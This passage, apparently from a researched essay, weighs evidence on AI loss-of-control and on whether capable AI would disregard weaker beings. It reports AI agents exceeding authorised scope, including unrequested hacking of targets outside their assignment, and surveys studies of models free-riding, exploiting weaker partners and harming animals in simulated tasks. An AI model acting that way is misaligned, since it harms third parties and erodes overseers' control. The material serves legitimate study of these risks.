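| OpenAI, August | Some training of its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned training run until 28 August |
| Anthropic, by the end of August | External hacking evaluations, and riskier training environments for several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools |
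| OpenAI, September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra |

The last delay happened because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026).

People who expect humans to lose control can point out that OpenAI didn't link the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents until a week after it ended, when Hugging Face had already made it public. Those agents were far less capable than a superintelligence. In simulated tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a version of GPT-6 Astra without its usual safeguards against hacking carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web (September 2026) reported the results in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated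 supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and they differ in more than capability.

People who think control depends on access and institutions can cite the pauses as evidence. The companies owned the computers, so they could stop the agents and change how they trained them. They also accepted delays to valuable products, which counts against the claim that companies always give in to commercial pressure. None of these reports shows an agent preventing its developers from switching it off. Under the distinction Chin and colleagues draw, people briefly lost control of some AI systems without losing control of what they ultimately cared about.

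But the pauses are weaker evidence about whether people could control a superintelligent system, because the companies knew by then what had happened, could still stop the systems and did not yet depend on them for everything. The incidents show that people can correct failures of this size and that AI agents can exceed their authority without being superintelligent or hostile.

### Results that would shift each side

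Someone who expects a large gap to bring loss of control should become less confident if oversight keeps working as the gap grows. Researchers could test this by repeating the supervision experiments with each new generation of models, giving the stronger model a reason to deceive its supervisor and using long tasks that resemble real work. If weaker supervisors with time and good tools caught about the same share of bad behaviour at every gap, capability would matter less than step 3a assumes. It would also be reassuring if AI developers found unauthorised behaviour sooner in more capable systems, and if companies kept pausing when their competitors did not.

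Someone who expects institutions to keep humans in charge should become less confident if a system kept acting after its developers seriously tried to stop it. The same applies if developers judged a system unsafe but kept running it because a hospital network, an army or the company itself could no longer manage without it. Humans could lose control this way without being outwitted. Experiments could provide an earlier warning if supervisors failed even when the capability gap was small, or if people who could revoke an AI system's access repeatedly let it talk them out of doing so.

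## Evidence on how capability relates to concern for weaker beings

Humans are the only species whose treatment of less capable beings can serve as a precedent for step 3b, the prediction that a far more intelligent party will disregard a weaker one. *Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that people slaughter more than 70 billion farm animals and over 100 billion farmed fish a year. That is about 20 animals for every person alive, and many die after a fraction of their natural lifespan.

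Legal protection for animals has also grown. The British Parliament passed a law against the cruel treatment of cattle in 1822, a worldwide pause on commercial whaling began in 1986, and the European Union's ban on bare battery cages for hens took full effect in 2012. People who expect concern to widen as minds develop cite these laws as evidence, while those who share Harari's expectation that AI would treat humans as humans treat animals cite livestock farming.

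Neither side can use this record to isolate the effect of intelligence. Human brains have hardly changed since before farming began, so the growth of both the farms and the laws must come from changes in wealth, technology and culture. These changes gave people more power to harm animals and made it easier to spare them. People have often protected animals when they had to give up little to do so. By 1986, for example, other oils had replaced whale oil in most of its uses, whereas billions of people still want cheap meat. This fits Christiano's view that slight kindness can protect the weak when sparing them requires little sacrifice, but it is less reassuring for anyone who has something the stronger party wants.

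### Species or mental capacity

People might rank animals below humans because animals have lesser minds, or simply because they are not human. In *Humans first*, Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2022) separated the two explanations by asking American adults whom they would save.

In one experiment, 250 participants imagined a human and a chimpanzee with a fatal illness and enough medicine for only one. The instructions described two levels of mental capacity, and stressed that humans and chimpanzees at the same level had the same capacities and that all could suffer equally. The researchers excluded people who still rated the chimpanzees' minds lower. Even so, 66 per cent would save a human with lower capacity over a chimpanzee with higher capacity, and only 14 per cent would save the chimpanzee.

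A second experiment, with 253 participants, added chimpanzees and humans with abilities above the normal human level. A third, with 559, replaced the chimpanzees with monkeys or imaginary extraterrestrials.

| Who needed help | Chose the human | Treated them equally | Chose the non-human | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human or less capable chimpanzee | 85% | 13% | 2% | 1.64 |
| Human or equally capable chimpanzee | 70% | 27% | 3% | 1.07 |
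| Human or more capable chimpanzee | 53% | 18% | 29% | 0.42 |
| Human or monkey | 85% | 8% | 6% | 1.51 |
| Human or extraterrestrial from a species with basic minds | 60% | 32% | 8% | 0.80 |
| Human or extraterrestrial from a species with advanced minds | 55% | 36% | 9% | 0.65 |

The effect size is the distance between the average answer and the neutral midpoint, divided by the spread of the answers. An effect of 0.8 or more usually counts as large. People favoured humans in every row, so species mattered most. Mental capacity also mattered, since the preference for humans shrank as the chimpanzee became more capable. When the choice was between an extraterrestrial with an advanced mind and a human with a basic one, the average answer was to flip a coin.

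Caviola et al. (2018) found that people value some species less than others even after accounting for beliefs about the animals' intelligence and sentience.

The consequences for humans would depend on which principle an AI system adopted. If it ranked beings by mental capacity, it would put itself above humans. Many participants also thought that every individual should put its own species first, and an AI that agreed might put other AI systems first. Some participants believed that humans matter more no matter who is choosing, and humans would be safer if an AI shared that belief. All of these answers come from imaginary emergencies, and some participants may have found it hard to picture a chimpanzee cleverer than themselves.

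These experiments vary the abilities of the beings who need help, but step 3b also concerns the abilities of whoever decides. Caviola et al. (2025), in *Becoming speciesist*, found that children in the United States and Spain were less likely than adults to put humans ahead of monkeys, regardless of the mental capacities of each. Caviola and Capraro (2020), in *Liking but devaluing animals*, found in studies with 3,288 people that those asked to deliberate favoured humans over animals more than those asked to think emotionally.

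Adults reason better than children, but this does not seem to make them more generous to animals, and careful thought does not seem to make people more generous either. However, adults have also had longer to absorb a culture in which people eat animals, and deliberating does not make people more intelligent. Thinking emotionally also had a drawback, because it made people favour dogs over other animals.

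### Cooperation between equals

Intelligence seems to help people cooperate. In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2019), the economists Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos sorted participants into groups by score on a reasoning test. Each group played repeated rounds of the *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player gains by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The groups cooperated at similar rates at first, but the higher-scoring groups ended up cooperating much more. Intelligence mattered most when players had to give up a quick gain to keep a profitable partnership.

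An example shows why this is weak evidence about how the powerful treat the powerless. Suppose two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. After every round there is a three-in-four chance of another, so a game lasts four rounds on average. One player cooperates until the other defects, and then defects for the rest of the game. The other player can expect:

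- 4 × 3 = 12 points from cooperating throughout.
- 5 + (3 × 1) = 8 points from defecting throughout.
- 4 × 5 = 20 points from defecting throughout, if the partner is unable to retaliate and has to keep cooperating.

More generally, if δ is the chance of another round, cooperating with a partner who can retaliate pays when

3 / (1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ / (1 − δ)

which is true when δ is at least one half. An intelligent player may cooperate because she sees that betrayal would cost her more later. The same foresight would tell her to exploit a partner who cannot retaliate, unless she cares about that partner. Farmed animals are in that position, and humans might be too if they faced a superintelligent AI.

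### How language models rank humans and animals

Jotautaitė and colleagues gave the dilemmas about humans and chimpanzees to seven language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. When the human and the chimpanzee had equal capacities, all seven chose the neutral midpoint. When the chimpanzee was more capable, five models preferred to save it and two stayed neutral. When the human was more capable, six of the seven preferred to save the human, more strongly than people did. Most models also preferred to save the more capable of two humans, whereas most people thought it equally right to save either.

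In another set of dilemmas, two boats were sinking and the models could save only one boat. They nearly always chose to save one human over as many as 100 dogs or pigs, a stronger preference than adults showed. Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest that models give less weight than people do to species itself and more to mental capacity, and that they favour humans over dogs because they assume humans have greater mental capacity.

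This is the closest existing evidence for the worry that an AI would rank humans as humans rank animals. A system that kept this rule and became far more capable than us would have a reason to save another AI before a human. But the instructions drew attention to mental capacity, and nobody knows whether the models would have given as much weight to an irrelevant trait if the instructions had stressed it in the same way. Their training data may also have included these surveys.

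Language models could have learned from people to value beings according to their mental capacities. *Speciesist bias in AI* (2022) reports that the models are trained on text that reinforces the value placed on "higher" mental capacities, and in which writers often deny that animals have minds.

Jotautaitė and colleagues wrote SpeciesismBench, a set of 1,003 remarks such as praise for a soft pigskin jacket, to test whether more capable models show more concern for animals. On average, 17 models identified 86 per cent of the remarks as speciesist, meaning that they discriminate by species, but rated only 34 per cent as morally wrong. Capability made no consistent difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated 30 per cent as wrong, while the newer Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 versions rated 19 and 21 per cent as wrong. DeepSeek's reasoning model, however, scored 8 percentage points higher than its ordinary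 model. A low score shows a lack of concern only if the remarks are wrong, and many people who wear leather would deny that they are.

Four models complied 59 per cent of the time when asked to continue sentences about killing or eating pigs, cows and chickens. They refused 95 per cent of the time when the animals were cats, dogs or dolphins. These differences match Western custom much more closely than they match the animals' intelligence.

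*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' choices with people's in dilemmas about whom a driverless car should spare, and finds that larger models match people more closely. At the reported rate, the mismatch is only about a fifth smaller for a model ten times larger. This is mildly encouraging for humans, but it does not show concern for weaker beings in general, because people usually choose to spare humans over animals.

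### Sparing animals at a price

A language model may express concern for animals and still harm them when it has a job to do. *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh et al., 2026) tested this with a simulated farm where language models direct tractors harvesting corn. When an animal blocks the way, the model can drive over it, which uses no extra fuel, or steer around it, which usually uses two units. The tractors carry enough fuel to harvest the whole field without hitting anything.

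Nine models played 30 shifts each under instructions that listed moral conduct as one of three things their crew would be scored on. They also played without that instruction. These are the shares of encounters in which they drove over the animal, for the eight models with comparable results:

| Model | Told to act morally | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
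| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.4% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Small | 88.8% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

All nine models avoided almost every rock, which would have damaged the tractor, so they understood the controls. Brazilek and colleagues conclude that the kill rates do not follow the order of capability. But the two models at the bottom of the table are the only ones that cannot reason at length before answering. When the researchers switched off reasoning in Claude Haiku 4.5, its kill rate under the moral instruction rose from 4.5 to 94.3 per cent. Without the moral instruction, reasoning made little difference, and Haiku described a pig as "just an obstacle that gets flattened for free".

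So reasoning helped models apply a moral instruction, but it did not make them show concern for animals without one. Even with the instruction, adding four points about how the tractor worked raised Claude Sonnet 5's kill rate from about 3 to 18 per cent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from about 4 to 39. Sonnet 5 also killed more animals as steering around them used more fuel, from 17 per cent of encounters at one unit to 39 per cent at eight. When Brazilek and colleagues told Haiku and Sonnet 5 that the treatment of animals would be scored, both drove over fewer than 1 per cent.

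All nine models killed wild animals more often than farm animals. For example, they killed boars more often than pigs. This may be because farm animals are worth money to the farmer, in which case some of the apparent mercy was concern for property.

A similar pattern appears in *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026). Ten models booked outings for customers who never mentioned animal welfare. In Seville, for example, they could choose a bullfight, a flamenco show or a cathedral tour. An agent that picked at random would have avoided exploiting animals 65 per cent of the time. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, did so 64.7 per cent of the time, and the worst, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2, 19 per cent.

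The comparison with random choice may make the models look worse than they are. The researchers designed the harmful outing to fit the customer's request best, so the models may have chosen it to please the customer. Every model did better, by 17 to 77 percentage points, when the instructions came from a travel company that said it cared about animals. The two oldest models, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3.2, improved least. Newer models may simply follow instructions better, which would protect weaker beings only if someone gave the right instructions.

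The two tests also rank the models' kindness differently. Of the four models tested on both, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored best on the travel-agent test and worst on the farm test. If concern were a stable trait that rose or fell with capability, the rankings should have been more alike.

Developers can also try to train concern directly. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes experiments that train models on additional documents. It also describes a 26-question test of whether compassion for animals carries over to unfamiliar situations. Because developers make these training choices separately for each model, a correlation between capability and concern across today's models could reflect company policy more than any effect of intelligence.

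### Reasoning and selfishness in language models

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared ordinary models with related models that reason at length before answering. One task was a four-player *public goods game*. Suppose each player starts with 100 points and can keep them or put them in a common pot, which is doubled and divided equally among the players. A player who contributes gets back only 50 points from her own contribution, so she always does better by keeping her points. But if everyone contributes, everyone ends up with 200.

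The table shows how often each model cooperated in 100 trials of a single round:

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95 | 96 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 16 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 3 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 99 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 96 | 93 |

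The reasoning versions of the OpenAI and Gemini models cooperated far less than the versions without reasoning. Claude's level of cooperation hardly changed, and DeepSeek-V3 already cooperated little without reasoning. When Li and Shirado made GPT-4o work through the public goods game in 15 steps, its cooperation fell from 96 to 33 per cent.

Groups of four then played ten rounds. All-GPT-4o groups earned an average of 3,932 points, and all-o1 groups earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its partners because it benefited from their contributions while giving less. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) also describes reasoning models as free-riders in public goods games.

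Later work with more models does not support a general link between capability and selfishness. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The models were about equally good at coordination and strategy, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37 per cent of the time in a single prisoner's dilemma.

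A model's developer was a better predictor of cooperation than its size, reasoning ability or generation. Cooperation fell from 50.3 to 1.5 per cent across several generations of OpenAI's small models, but rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent across Google's Flash models. Anthropic's more capable models cooperated 69 to 72 per cent of the time, and its cheaper ones about 40 per cent. The opposite trends across developers suggest that differences in training outweigh any general effect of capability.

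The last round of a game with a known end is more relevant to step 3b, because the other player can no longer retaliate. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87 per cent of the time in the first round and never in the tenth and last. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the last round, compared with 10 to 20 per cent for people. Affonso thinks Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that it may not have worked out that defecting was safe.

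A model that always cooperates may be generous, but high cooperation can also come from not responding to the partner or situation at all. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), the open model Qwen cooperated every time, whether it kept the same partner or met new ones, while people changed their behaviour. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that cooperation by GPT-OSS-20B fell from 99 to 25 per cent as the number of past rounds it could see grew from 1 to 80, while Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3 stayed at 100 per cent.

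Generosity to a similar partner may not extend to a very different one. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), researchers told models how similar the other player was to them. The effect varied greatly between models. The GPT model always defected. The Claude model's cooperation peaked at 70 per cent of the time when the stated similarity was 80 per cent, and it never cooperated when the stated similarity was higher. How an AI treats copies of itself is therefore not a reliable guide to how it would treat humans.

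### Models with power over other models

In most of these games, both players have equal power. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) comes closer to the relationship in step 3b. Several models share a resource that runs out if they take too much, and in some versions one model has power over the others. The survival rate fell by 34.5 per cent in the mildest of three unequal versions and by 87.3 per cent in the most unequal. The dominant models took more and usually gave less cooperative reasons. In the most unequal version, human raters judged 50 per cent of GPT-4o's reasoning cooperative when it was dominant and 88 per cent when it was subordinate.

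The dominant models had power because the researchers gave it to them, not because they were more intelligent. Power may therefore reduce restraint even without a capability gap. But the effect was not universal. In one version, Gemini 3.1 Flash took only slightly more than its share when it had power over the others, and GPT-4o's reasoning was about equally cooperative in both roles.

In *When Agents Lie* (2026), models announced their plans before playing a game about splitting a restaurant bill. A single Llama model among Claude models earned an average of 0.02 points per round, while the Claude models earned 2.62. A Claude model among GPT models earned the same as the GPT models. Llama lost because it believed what the others announced, and it lost more when it could see more announcements, so the result is not clear evidence that stronger models exploit weaker ones. In several other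 games, the differences were small.

### Separating ability from training and power

Existing tests cannot show how a superintelligence would treat weaker beings, because no tested model far exceeds humans in every domain. In a better experiment, researchers would train models of different sizes on the same text and with the same rewards. They would then give each model a task that it could do best only by harming a weaker being. They would vary that being's abilities separately from its capacity to suffer, and make sure that it could not retaliate. They would also have to keep the models from detecting that the task tested their concern for weaker beings.

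If larger models spared fewer of these beings, or any model spared fewer as the beings became less capable, that would support step 3b. The evidence would be stronger if the pattern held across developers and without instructions that mentioned morality. If size made no difference, the values developers trained into the models would matter more than the gap. If larger models spared more beings even when nobody had trained or told them to, that would support the view that intelligence brings moral concern. Proponents of that view would still have to show that the models had not just picked up more of the kindness in human writing.

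The Shepherd Test, proposed by Bouneffouf and colleagues, would place an advanced AI among weaker agents in a long-running simulation. To pass, the AI must show limited care for the weaker agents while also controlling them, using them for its own goals and giving high priority to its own survival. Because the test measures whether an AI can manage weaker beings as humans manage animals, a pass would give humans little reassurance about how the AI would treat them.
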